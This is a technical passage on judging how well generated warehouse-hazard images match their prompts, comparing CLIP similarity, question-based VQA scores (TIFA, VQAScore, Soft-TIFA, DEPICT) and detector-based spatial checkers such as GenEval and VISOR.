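Let s be the sum of the parts, scaled to length one, and let w be a unit vector perpendicular to s and to all the single-object embeddings. If the image with the yellow strap is at s + 0.1w and the image with the brown strap is at s − 0.1w, both scaled to length one, their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.98. This is below 1, so it meets the binding requirement. The extra component reduces each image's similarity to every object name by the same half a per cent, so the names stay in the same order and the basic-content requirement still holds.

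If the full captions get the same component, each has a cosine of 1 with its own image and 0.98 with the swapped one, so the correct caption scores higher.

One extra dimension is enough to distinguish every swap of this kind. We can number the objects and the colours in any order, then add 0.1w when the lower-numbered object has the lower-numbered colour and subtract it otherwise. Swapping the colours always reverses the sign. A similar rule would separate "strap on box" from "box on strap".

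The argument about relations has the same gap. It assumes that an image should be as dissimilar as possible to captions that don't describe it. If those captions contribute nothing to the image's embedding, the contradiction disappears.

Kang and colleagues tested whether random noise would fix the embedding space and found that the embeddings of swapped scenes still had a cosine close to 1. But unlike w, random noise carries no information about the arrangement. A cosine of 0.98 is also close to 1, yet it leaves enough difference between embeddings to rank two captions correctly.

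So the proof describes what happens if an encoder is optimized only to represent which objects are present, and CLIP's training pushes it toward this. It doesn't establish that a good space is impossible.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the lemma describes CLIP fairly well in practice. Sums of object embeddings accounted for 75–84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of two-object images. But the embedding of a red cube was not simply "red" plus "cube", so the sum of object embeddings could still preserve which colour belonged to which object. They also trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes. Given enough combinations of objects and attributes, these models learned to bind combinations they had never seen, which is hard to reconcile with a general impossibility.

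### Information that the score misses

A low score on these tests might mean the embeddings lack the information, or the cosine between them doesn't reflect it. Koishigarina and colleagues used linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, to distinguish these possibilities. They trained each probe to predict the colour of one object in a two-object scene.

The probes were 95–99% accurate using image embeddings alone and at least 99% accurate using text embeddings alone, where chance was 12% or 25%. Yet CLIP itself matched the image to the correct caption, rather than one with the colours swapped, only 50–56% of the time. Both embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but they encode it differently, and comparing them loses it.

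As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the evidence is stronger for images. It is weaker for images with many objects, where the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%.

Whether an image embedding keeps the positions of objects depends on the picture. On the What'sUp photographs, which show just two objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou recovered left and right from the embedding with 77–99% accuracy by isolating the part that changes when the photograph is mirrored. They then searched a million captions for a wording that would let the ordinary score use this information. They found none for nine of the ten encoders. For the tenth, the best wording was garbled English that nobody would type, and it typically reached about 68% accuracy.

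On cluttered everyday photographs, the probes did no better than guessing when recovering left and right from the embedding. An image encoder typically divides the picture into a grid of patches, computes a vector for each, and then pools these vectors into one embedding. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used the patch vectors instead, they recovered left and right with 72–75% accuracy on a subset of the same photographs.

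A warehouse scene with a worker, a box, shelves and a strap is more like the cluttered photographs than the tidy ones, so for hazard images, pooling may well lose the relations between objects before anyone computes a score.

### How far repairs get

The right repair depends on why the score loses relations between objects. If the image and text embeddings both contain the relations but in different forms, a simple transformation might align them. If pooling removes the relations, a repair has to use the individual patch embeddings. If CLIP never learned to connect relations with words because its training was too easy, training on harder captions should help.

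Researchers have tried all three, and What'sUp allows a rough comparison. The models use different versions of CLIP and different training data, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Method | What'sUp accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 31–32% |
| Linear map, trained on attribute swaps | 31% |
| Linear map, trained on spatial captions | 54% |
| Patch-by-word similarity map | 63–64% |
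| Training on harder captions | 28–33% |

Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied CLIP's text embeddings by a learned matrix and left CLIP itself unchanged. On synthetic scenes, CLIP then chose the right caption over a colour-swapped one 95% of the time, up from 58%. This is evidence against Kang and colleagues' view that re-projecting the embeddings can't help, at least for colours. But training on colours did not help with positions, and even a version trained on spatial captions, using half of What'sUp, reached only 54% on the other half. The version trained on the COCO photograph collection also reduced accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

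Kang and colleagues' method keeps the image patches and compares each one with every word or word piece in the caption, which produces a grid of similarities. A small neural network, trained on about 20,000 examples, turns the grid into a score. Words such as "left of" don't correspond to any particular patch, so the method replaces the rows for those words with fixed patterns that the network can learn to recognise. Without those patterns, accuracy on What'sUp fell from 63% to 49%.

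The gains are smaller when captions are written in more natural language. On SugarCrepe captions with swapped objects, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%, even though a language model simplified the captions first. Prompts based on accident reports are likely at least as difficult.

Using patches isn't enough by itself. *BindCLIP* (2026) found that pooling the similarities between words and patches gave worse results on SugarCrepe than ordinary CLIP. Two captions can both match the same region without penalty, so the total measures whether things are present but not which description belongs to which thing.

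A more direct approach estimates each named object's position from the image patches that match it, then compares the positions. Li and colleagues did this with an unmodified CLIP and raised its accuracy on left and right from 50% to 90%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's version averaged 87% on their large photograph collection when they supplied the two objects and the relation, but 63% when software extracted these from an ordinary sentence.

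Training on harder captions has had its most disappointing results on positions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included similar images and captions with rearranged words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised the score on ARO's relation questions from 63% to 81%. But it reached only 33% on What'sUp, and four later models of the same general kind scored 28–33%, according to *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025).

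One reason, suggested by Li and colleagues' unrelated images, is that much of what NegCLIP learned was to prefer captions that sound right. On the test that swaps who does what to whom, NegCLIP scored 85% and CLIP scored 73%. With unrelated images, NegCLIP still scored 63% and CLIP scored 41%. The correct image added 22 percentage points to NegCLIP's score, compared with 31 to CLIP's.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, in some cases using only captions that stated a relation. The models' average accuracy on left and right was 50.0%. Even after this training, the text embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, probably because the two words appear in almost the same contexts. The models saw about 370,000 different images, compared with CLIP's 400 million, so a much larger training run might give different results.

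### Captions that the strap image cannot rule out

Suppose a score really did depend only on which objects and properties are present. The table compares the strap prompt with several alternatives.

| Alternative caption | What changes | Can the score detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A box lies across a warehouse walkway. A worker carrying a yellow plastic strap walks towards it. | The strap and the box trade places | No |
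| A plastic strap lies across a yellow warehouse walkway. A worker carrying a box walks towards it. | The walkway is yellow instead of the strap | No |
| A yellow plastic strap lies beside a warehouse walkway. A worker carrying a box walks towards it. | The strap is out of the way | No |
| A yellow plastic strap lies across a warehouse walkway. A worker carrying a box walks away from it. | The worker is leaving the hazard | No |
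| A yellow plastic strap lies coiled on a warehouse shelf. A worker carrying a box walks past it. | The strap is in storage | Only from the shelf and the missing walkway |
| A worker carrying a box walks along a warehouse walkway. | There is no strap | Yes |

The first two alternatives use exactly the same words as the prompt. A generated warehouse will often show both shelves and a walkway, however the strap is arranged, so the shelf caption can be harder to distinguish than it looks.

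CLIP scored 73% on who does what to whom, so it is not quite this limited and might sometimes distinguish the strap on the floor from the strap in the worker's hands. It also almost never gives two captions exactly the same score. Li and colleagues found no ties between captions with swapped objects, even where accuracy was near chance. A researcher who sees 0.78 for "across" and 0.76 for "beside" could therefore easily mistake the difference for evidence.

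Negation is also a problem because many hazards consist of something missing, such as a guardrail or a harness. On NegBench, a test of negated captions where guessing gives 25% accuracy, Kang and colleagues report 38–42% for CLIP and 26–30% for SigLIP. Checking that the image scores low against "a guardrail" is safer than scoring it against "no guardrail".

The same approach can help with cancelled hazards. If an image scores high for "a barrier in a warehouse walkway", a person should look at it, because the score can't show whether the barrier closes off the strap or stands several metres behind the worker.

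## Breaking the prompt into questions about the image

A similarity score doesn't show which part of a prompt the image fails to match. To find out, a researcher can turn the prompt into questions, ask a visual question answering (VQA) model each one about the image, and combine the answers. For example, the model answers "Is there a strap?" separately from "Does the strap lie across the walkway?"

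Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, set the pattern for this approach. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the elements of the prompt, such as objects, actions, colours and counts, and writes two questions about each. For the word "three" in "A photo of three dogs", it writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", along with the possible answers.
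2. UnifiedQA, a model that reads only text, answers each question from the prompt. A program discards the question if the two models disagree.
3. A VQA model answers the remaining questions from the image.

The TIFA score is the share of questions that the VQA model answers as the prompt requires:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Here N is the number of questions, a_i is the right answer according to the prompt, and â_i is the VQA model's answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

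Hu and colleagues compared TIFA scores with people's ratings of 800 generated images. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two order the images, was 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. They also had people answer 1,029 of the questions, and the best VQA model agreed with them 84.5% of the time. Fewer than a quarter of its answers that counted against an image were mistakes, and the rest reflected real faults in the images. The images came from generators of 2023 and earlier, which made many errors. With a better generator and the same VQA model, the VQA model's mistakes would make up a larger share of the failures.

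### Questions that depend on other questions

A VQA model can contradict itself by answering "no" to "is there a motorcycle?" and then "yes" to "is the motorcycle blue?" *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a set of questions that each cover a single fact. No two questions overlap, and together they cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. The set also records which questions depend on others, since "is the strap yellow?" makes sense only if there is a strap.

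A language model first breaks the prompt into small units, such as (strap), (strap, yellow) and (lies across, strap, walkway). It then writes a yes/no question for each unit and lists the dependencies. If v_i is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and D(i) is the set of questions that question i depends on, the score is

$$\text{DSG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \prod_{j\in D(i)} v_j$$

A "no" therefore counts as a "no" to every question that depends on it.

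Suppose the generated walkway has no strap, only a yellow line painted on the floor. The VQA model correctly answers that there is no strap, but because of the paint it also answers that the strap is yellow and lies across the walkway. If the only other two questions, about the walkway and the worker, also get a "yes", the share of "yes" answers is 4/5. With dependencies, the score is 2/5, because the strap's color and position can't count as correct when there is no strap.

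Cho and colleagues tested the rule with PaLI, a Google VQA model, on images from three generators. With the rule, PaLI's agreement with people on individual questions rose from 65.2% to 73.8%. In a separate test of whole-image scores, the correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.571. The rule is therefore mostly useful to people who read the individual answers, as anyone checking for a particular hazard should.

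PaLI's agreement with people was 84% on colours and 78% on spatial relations, but 70% on actions, 67% on counts and 59% on materials. It was also too lenient, rating 80–84% of the three generators' details as right, while people put the figure at 59–66%. Using a lenient model as a filter risks letting bad images through.

### One question for the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt into questions can lose some of its meaning. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt describing one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily. The Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which has no clear answer when the picture contains two people.

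Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question and takes the probability of "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{prompt\}’? Please answer yes or no.”})$$

The probability is more informative than the answer alone, since 0.55 and 0.99 would both count as "yes". Lin and colleagues also trained a model for this purpose, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can affect how the model processes the image. In many other VLMs, the image comes before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes it.

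*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross et al., 2026) compared VQAScore with generated questions on TIFA's 800 images, using the same five VLMs for both. VQAScore had the higher rank correlation with human ratings for four of the five. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest, it reached 0.75, against 0.66 for generated questions. The comparison slightly favours VQAScore, because it kept the probability of an answer, while answers to the generated questions were only marked right or wrong.

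VQAScore also returns a single number, which is a drawback for hazard images. If the strap image gets 0.6, the researcher can't tell whether the colour or the position lowered the score.

### What an average hides

Soft-TIFA keeps both the separate questions and the probabilities. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, ask one question about each element of the prompt and record p_i, the probability that the VQA model gives to the right answer. They then take either the arithmetic or the geometric mean:

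$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The table applies both to two images made from the strap prompt. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Question | Strap coiled on a shelf | Grey strap across the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a strap? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Is the strap yellow? | 0.95 | 0.20 |
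| Is there a walkway? | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Is a worker carrying a box? | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Does the strap lie across the walkway? | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Minimum** | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first image contains no trip hazard, yet its arithmetic mean of 0.81 looks like a pass. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a low value, but the image could easily pass at 0.70 too, so only the minimum makes the failure obvious.

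Longer prompts make this worse. If 19 questions each score 0.97 and the one about the hazard scores 0.20, the arithmetic mean is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.90. A prompt based on an accident report could easily need 20 questions.

The geometric mean does work when the VQA model assigns a probability near zero to the details that are wrong. Kamath and colleagues show an image generated from "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The VQA model assigned a probability below one in a million to each count being correct and 0.99 to everything else. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

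Taking the minimum doesn't solve the problem either. The grey strap in the second column is still a trip hazard, though it's the wrong colour, and it gets the same minimum as the strap on the shelf. The two columns contain the same five numbers in a different order, so no formula that treats all the questions alike can give them different scores.

The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which questions matter. Let R be the set of required questions, meaning those about the hazard-defining relation and the things it connects. The rule is to accept an image only if

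$$\min_{i\in R}\, p_i \ge t$$

for some threshold t. In the example, R contains the questions about the strap, the walkway and the strap's position across it. With t = 0.8, the rule rejects the shelf image and accepts the grey strap. The remaining questions can still help to rank the accepted images. A different use may need a different list. A researcher testing whether detectors miss straps that blend into the floor would make the colour required as well.

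Sometimes the required answer is "no". Requiring a "no" to "Does a barrier close off the walkway?" catches images in which a barrier removes the hazard, an error that every question taken from the prompt would miss.

Each required question increases the chance of rejecting a good image. If a VQA model passes good images 90% of the time on each of three questions, and its mistakes are independent, 73% of the good images pass all three. That loss is usually acceptable because replacements are easy to generate. The larger danger is that the rule rejects images in which the strap is hard to see. A detector trained on the rest would learn only from obvious straps, so someone should check a sample of the rejected images.

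### The GenEval 2 test

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 after finding that the automatic checker of an older benchmark, GenEval, no longer matched human judgments well. The new benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements, where an element is an object, an attribute, a relation or a count. Templates combine these elements mostly at random, which gives prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". The same templates produce the questions, so every element has a question.

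For the human study, annotators looked at images from eight generators, covering half of the benchmark, and marked each element as right or wrong. One person judged each image. In a pilot with three people per image, all three agreed 91% of the time.

The best generator on this test, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, even after a language model had added detail to the prompts. Most of this gap is expected, because if each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would be entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58% of the three-element prompts entirely right but only 4% of the ten-element ones. Requiring every detail of a long hazard description would therefore leave very few images, which is another reason to keep the list of required elements short.

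The generators were weakest on relations and counts. The table shows how often people judged each kind of element correct in images generated from the original prompts.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 88% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% |
| Bagel | 93% | 76% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99% | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% |

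The hazard in the strap scene depends on position, and even the best of these 2024 and 2025 models got positions wrong 30% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Kamath and colleagues then tested which score best separates fully correct images from the others. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the results were:

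| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 0.945 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.930 |
| VQAScore | 0.924 |
| TIFA | 0.916 |

All four are high and the differences are small. The order also depends on the VLM. With GPT-4o, VQAScore reached 0.912 and the geometric mean 0.906.

There are two reasons not to expect 0.945 on hazard images. First, the test counted a wrong colour as much as a wrong relation, so the figure doesn't measure how well the score detects a missing hazard. Second, short prompts succeed far more often than long ones, so a score that merely fell as prompts got longer would rank many pairs correctly, but it would be useless for choosing between two images made from the same prompt.

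The VQA model clearly disagreed with people on only one skill, verbs. Across the four generators in the table above, people judged 65% of the verbs correct, while the VQA model's average score was 31%. The model was too strict on verbs, whereas PaLI was too lenient overall. The verbs were "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over", all between animals, so the result may not apply to a worker carrying a box. Still, using one threshold for every question is probably a mistake, because a threshold that suits "Is there a strap?" might reject most of the good images on "Is the worker walking towards the strap?"

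The age of the VLM also matters. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less with human judgments on images from generators released after the VLM it uses. Soft-TIFA's agreement held up better, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar-looking images. A researcher who switches to a new generator should check the scores against human judgments again.

### Prompts that say something is absent

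Gecko is another method that scores each question by its probability. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) reports that Gecko consistently performed best on three tasks, including scoring single images and ranking generators. It also reports that comparing scoring methods on only one task, or with only one way of collecting human ratings, can be misleading about which method is better.

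*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods such as Gecko and Soft-TIFA for usually assuming that the right answer to every question is "yes". For a prompt about a roof edge with no guardrail, the right answer to "Is there a guardrail?" is "no", so a faithful image gets a low score.

DEPICT, the method that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the same VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. Write p and n for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the image, and p′ and n′ for those from the prompt. The agreement on question k, and the weight of that question, are

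$$a_k = p_k\,p'_k + n_k\,n'_k \qquad\qquad w_k = |p'_k - n'_k|$$

Suppose the image correctly shows no guardrail, and the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 from the image and 0.03 from the prompt, with the rest going to "no". A method that treats "yes" as the correct answer scores the question 0.04. The agreement is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.93. The weight is 0.94 because the prompt makes the answer clear. The final score averages the ordinary VQAScore and the weighted mean of the agreements.

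Ramos and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with eleven VLMs. The table shows the results with one of them, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns are rank correlations with human ratings. The Winoground column is the share of cases in which a method correctly matched both images with both captions, and the NegBench column is the share in which it picked the right caption out of four.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA images | RichHF | Winoground | NegBench |
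|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

A current VLM can often tell who is doing what to whom in an image. In the Winoground column, these methods score well above CLIP. On the same measure, Lin and colleagues reported 7.8% for CLIPScore and 85.5% for people.

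On NegBench, Soft-TIFA's accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing. Changing only the scoring rule, from the probability of "yes" to the agreement, raises its accuracy to 88%. VQAScore doesn't have this problem because its single question includes the word "no".

DEPICT's lead over the best rival is statistically clear on GenAI-Bench and NegBench, but not on the other three. VQAScore beats Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench and loses to it on the TIFA images, which is the kind of disagreement the Gecko work warns about. Ramos and colleagues tested only the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA, using their own questions, so the table doesn't show how the geometric version, which did best on GenEval 2, would perform.

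For hazard images, I would use DEPICT's agreement rule without the final averaging. The required-question rule works just as well with a_k in place of p_k.

### Questions that nobody asked

A set of questions can miss part of the prompt. The five questions in the strap example leave out that the worker is walking towards the strap, so an image of the worker walking away would get the same answers. Automatic methods also miss things. When Ramos and colleagues used the Davidsonian method of splitting captions, it returned nothing for 47% of the captions in NegBench's negation group. The safest remedy is for a person to write the required questions. A project with a few dozen kinds of hazard needs only a few dozen short lists of questions.

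### Answers that don't come from the image

A VQA model may also answer based on what is usual rather than what the image shows. Chen and colleagues mention that these models have a known tendency to answer "yes". In an extreme case, Cho and colleagues asked PaLI whether the writing in an image matched the prompt, and it nearly always answered "yes" as long as there was some writing. A model could likewise answer that a yellow line on a warehouse floor matches the prompt just because there is a line.

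Having the VLM answer each question twice, once from the prompt and once from the image, doesn't protect against this. Ramos and colleagues point out that if the VLM makes the same assumption both times, the error counts as agreement. They suggest using a different model for each answer. A simple control is to ask the required questions about pictures known to contain no strap. If the model often answers "yes", its answers about the generated images are unreliable.

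Small objects are a related problem, since a model that can't make out an object has to rely mostly on what is usual. CLIP-FlanT5 gets its visual information from a CLIP image encoder, so a strap only a couple of pixels wide may be lost during encoding. Newer VLMs may see more detail, but TIFA and GenEval 2 group their results by type of element, not by size, and give no estimate for thin objects. Cropping the image to the walkway and asking the question again would be an easy second check.

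### What the prompt never mentions

None of the questions so far would reveal that the strap merges with the worker's boot. The Davidsonian requirements forbid a question about this, because the questions may cover only what is in the prompt. DEPICT's instructions for writing questions also exclude anything about how well the image depicts something.

Detecting physical errors also doesn't improve a score's agreement with the human ratings. Hu and colleagues told raters to judge how well the image matched the text, not its quality. Kamath and colleagues did ask raters separately whether objects were well formed, but told them that an image of a laptop floating above a dog could still be good quality. A score can therefore agree closely with these ratings even if it never penalizes physical errors such as a hovering strap.

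In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by training two small VLMs to write extra questions about likely faults, such as fused or floating objects. The models also list the objects in the image and write questions about each one's shape, texture and completeness. The training data came from a much larger VLM, without any human ratings, so the small models probably share that model's blind spots.

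The larger DynEval model's scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings on five of seven benchmarks. But those ratings were of overall alignment, so the correlations don't measure how often the model detects a floating object.

Averaging also hides single errors in image quality. For an image with six to ten objects, DynEval asks about 32 questions on image quality and scores each from 1 to 5. If one answer drops from 5 to 1 because the strap merges with the boot, the quality average falls by about 0.13. Quality makes up half of the total, so the final score falls by about 0.06. A researcher who wants to reject that image has to put "Are the strap and the boot separate objects?" on the required list.

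## Locating objects and measuring their relations

Some checkers first locate the objects in an image and then calculate the relation between them from their positions. If the verdict is wrong, a person can see whether the checker found the wrong object or applied the wrong rule. A VQA model that answers "yes" to "Does the strap lie across the walkway?" doesn't show which pixels it identified as the strap.

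These checkers use up to four steps:

1. An object detector looks for each object and returns a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A segmentation model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object.
3. A depth model estimates how far away each pixel is.
4. A fixed rule turns these measurements into a verdict.

### The rules in coordinates

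Pixel coordinates start at the top left corner of the image, so x grows to the right and y grows downwards. Let (x_A, y_A) be the centre of object A's box, and w_A and h_A its width and height. Under the simplest rules, A is left of B if x_A < x_B, and above B if y_A < y_B.

These rules give a verdict even when two objects almost coincide and their centres are one pixel apart. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, therefore added a margin that grows with the size of the objects:

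$$\text{A is left of B if } x_A < x_B - c\,(w_A+w_B)$$

$$\text{A is above B if } y_A < y_B - c\,(h_A+h_B)$$

Setting c = 0.1 agreed best with people. At that value, two boxes each 200 pixels wide need centres more than 40 pixels apart.

Checking whether one object is in front of another requires a depth estimate. If d is the estimated distance from the camera, A is in front of B when d_A < d_B. *REVISION* (2024) reads d at the centre of each object's box, which can miss the object. The centre of a table's box, for example, may fall between the legs, where the depth is that of the wall behind. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) instead averages the depth over the whole mask. It rescales depth so that the nearest point in the image is 0 and the farthest is 255, and its pass mark works out to a gap of about 17 to 21 units. Because these units are relative to the image's depth range, two objects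 a metre apart at the far end of a long warehouse aisle may differ by only a few units, so a correct image would fail.

### Does the strap cross the walkway?

None of these rules covers "lies across", so the researcher has to write one. Suppose the image is 1,000 pixels square and a segmentation model has marked the walkway's floor. (All the coordinates here are invented.) The walkway narrows with distance. Its left edge runs from (200, 1000) at the bottom of the image to (400, 600) at the far end, and its right edge from (800, 1000) to (600, 600). At height y, the floor therefore stretches between

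$$x_L = 400 - \frac{y-600}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_R = 600 + \frac{y-600}{2}$$

The strap's box runs from x = 250 to x = 720 and from y = 795 to y = 805. At y = 800, the floor stretches from x = 300 to x = 700. The share of the walkway's width that the strap covers is

$$\frac{\min(720,700)-\max(250,300)}{700-300} = \frac{400}{400} = 1$$

so the strap crosses the whole walkway. The table compares it with two straps that don't.

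| Strap | Its box | Inside the walkway's box? | Share of the strap on the floor mask | Share of the width covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the walkway | x 250–720, y 795–805 | Yes | 85% | 100% |
| Beside the walkway | x 640–780, y 645–655 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Along the walkway | x 495–505, y 650–950 | Yes | 100% | 2–4% |

The walkway's bounding box contains all three straps, because an upright rectangle around a tapering floor includes a lot of ground on either side. The mask excludes that ground, but the strap that lies lengthwise still overlaps it the most. Only the share of the walkway's width that each strap spans identifies the right image. Requiring 100% would be too strict, since people can trip over a strap that stops short of one edge, so someone who knows the hazard should choose the cutoff.

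Real masks are messier because the worker and the strap hide part of the floor, so the program has to reconstruct the edges. An unmarked concrete floor may have no visible edges at all. The calculation would also pass a strap hovering just above the floor, an error that physical checks need to catch.

### VISOR and T2I-CompBench++

Most checkers of this kind come from benchmarks that compare image generators. *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* (Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called VISOR. According to *InfSplign* (2025), its prompts combine 80 kinds of everyday object in 6,320 ordered pairs, each with four relations (left, right, above and below). The OWL-ViT detector looks for both objects, and a program compares the centres of their bounding boxes.

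VISOR reports object accuracy, the share of images in which the detector finds both objects. The main VISOR score is the share in which the detector finds both objects and their relation is correct. Conditional VISOR is the main score divided by object accuracy, so it measures how often the relation is correct when the detector finds both objects.

The choice between VISOR and conditional VISOR can change the conclusion. *REVISION* extended VISOR to "in front of" and "behind" and used it to test a method of guiding Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rendered scenes. The method produced both objects more often, but when both appeared, they were in the right order less often. At one setting, object accuracy rose from 41.5% to 58.3% and VISOR from 27.2% to 29.6%, while conditional VISOR, which is VISOR divided by object accuracy, fell from 65% to 51%, about what guessing would give. Conditional VISOR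 also fell at the other two settings, though by less.

*Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) prefers the conditional score for comparing generators. The unconditional test is right for filtering hazard images because an image with no strap is useless.

*T2I-CompBench++* (2023) is a broader benchmark with 8,000 prompts. Its 2D and 3D relation sets each have 300 validation prompts, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024). The UniDet detector supplies the bounding boxes. This benchmark too compares the boxes' centres, a method that *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) describes as often inaccurate in complex scenes.

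In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) tested six generators on both T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, a benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues. The best model, Infinity-8B, scored 0.365 on 2D relations in T2I-CompBench++ and 0.578 on positions in GenEval, while SDXL scored 0.215 and 0.105, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Both benchmarks ranked Infinity-8B first and the same two models last. Shahabadi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the results don't depend on the scoring method. But GenEval relies on both rules and detectors, although the paper describes it as relying on rules rather than detectors, and two checkers that start with a detector can easily share its mistakes.

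### The original GenEval

GenEval has 553 prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. A generator makes four images for each prompt. The checker then handles each image as follows:

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on the COCO photograph collection, returns a box and a mask for every object it finds with a confidence above 0.3. For counting, the cutoff is 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many copies of the same object.
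2. The program checks that each object in the prompt is present. Extra objects don't matter except in the counting task, so three books and two laptops pass for "a book and a laptop".
3. If the prompt gives a number, the program compares it with the number of detections.
4. If the prompt gives a position, the program applies the rules with the 0.1 margin.
5. If the prompt gives a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP then chooses the best match among ten colours.
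6. The image counts as correct only if it passes every check that applies. If it fails, the program reports the reason, such as a missing object or a wrong count.

The final score is the average over the six tasks.

The colour step crops and masks the image to isolate each object, because CLIP has trouble matching properties to objects. Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement with people on the two-colour task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole image and 0.49 after cropping and masking. CLIP can identify a colour reasonably well when it is given only one object.

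To test GenEval as a whole, Ghosh and colleagues had five people annotate each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, using a threshold tuned for each task.

GenEval agreed with people 82% of the time on the position task, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. GenEval marked only 3%, 7% and 13% of positions as correct for the study's three image sources. These figures imply that a checker that rejected every image would have agreed with people at least about 75% of the time. With so few correctly positioned images, the study couldn't show much about how GenEval treats them.

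The detector also limits what GenEval can check, because it recognizes only COCO's 80 object classes. The worker is the only thing in the strap prompt that belongs to one of them. A hazard project needs an open-vocabulary detector, such as OWL-ViT, which looks for whatever object the researcher names.

### Where flat geometry fails

Kamath and colleagues point out that GenEval is likely to reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table. The table's legs reach the floor, so its box surrounds the suitcase. Suppose the table's box runs from y = 300 to y = 700 and the suitcase's from y = 400 to y = 700. Their centres, at 500 and 550, are 50 pixels apart, which is less than the margin of 0.1 × (400 + 300) = 70, so the suitcase fails the test for "below". If the suitcase were 200 pixels tall, its centre would be 100 pixels below the table's and the margin would be 60, so it would pass. The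 result depends on the suitcase's height, even though the suitcase is under the table in both cases.

Unusual camera angles cause a similar problem. If the camera looks straight down at a cup above a couch, their centres may nearly coincide in the image. Kamath and colleagues told their annotators to accept "above" if it was true either in the scene or on the flat image, while GenEval's rule tests only the flat image. A safety analysis of a load hanging above a worker depends on their positions in the scene.

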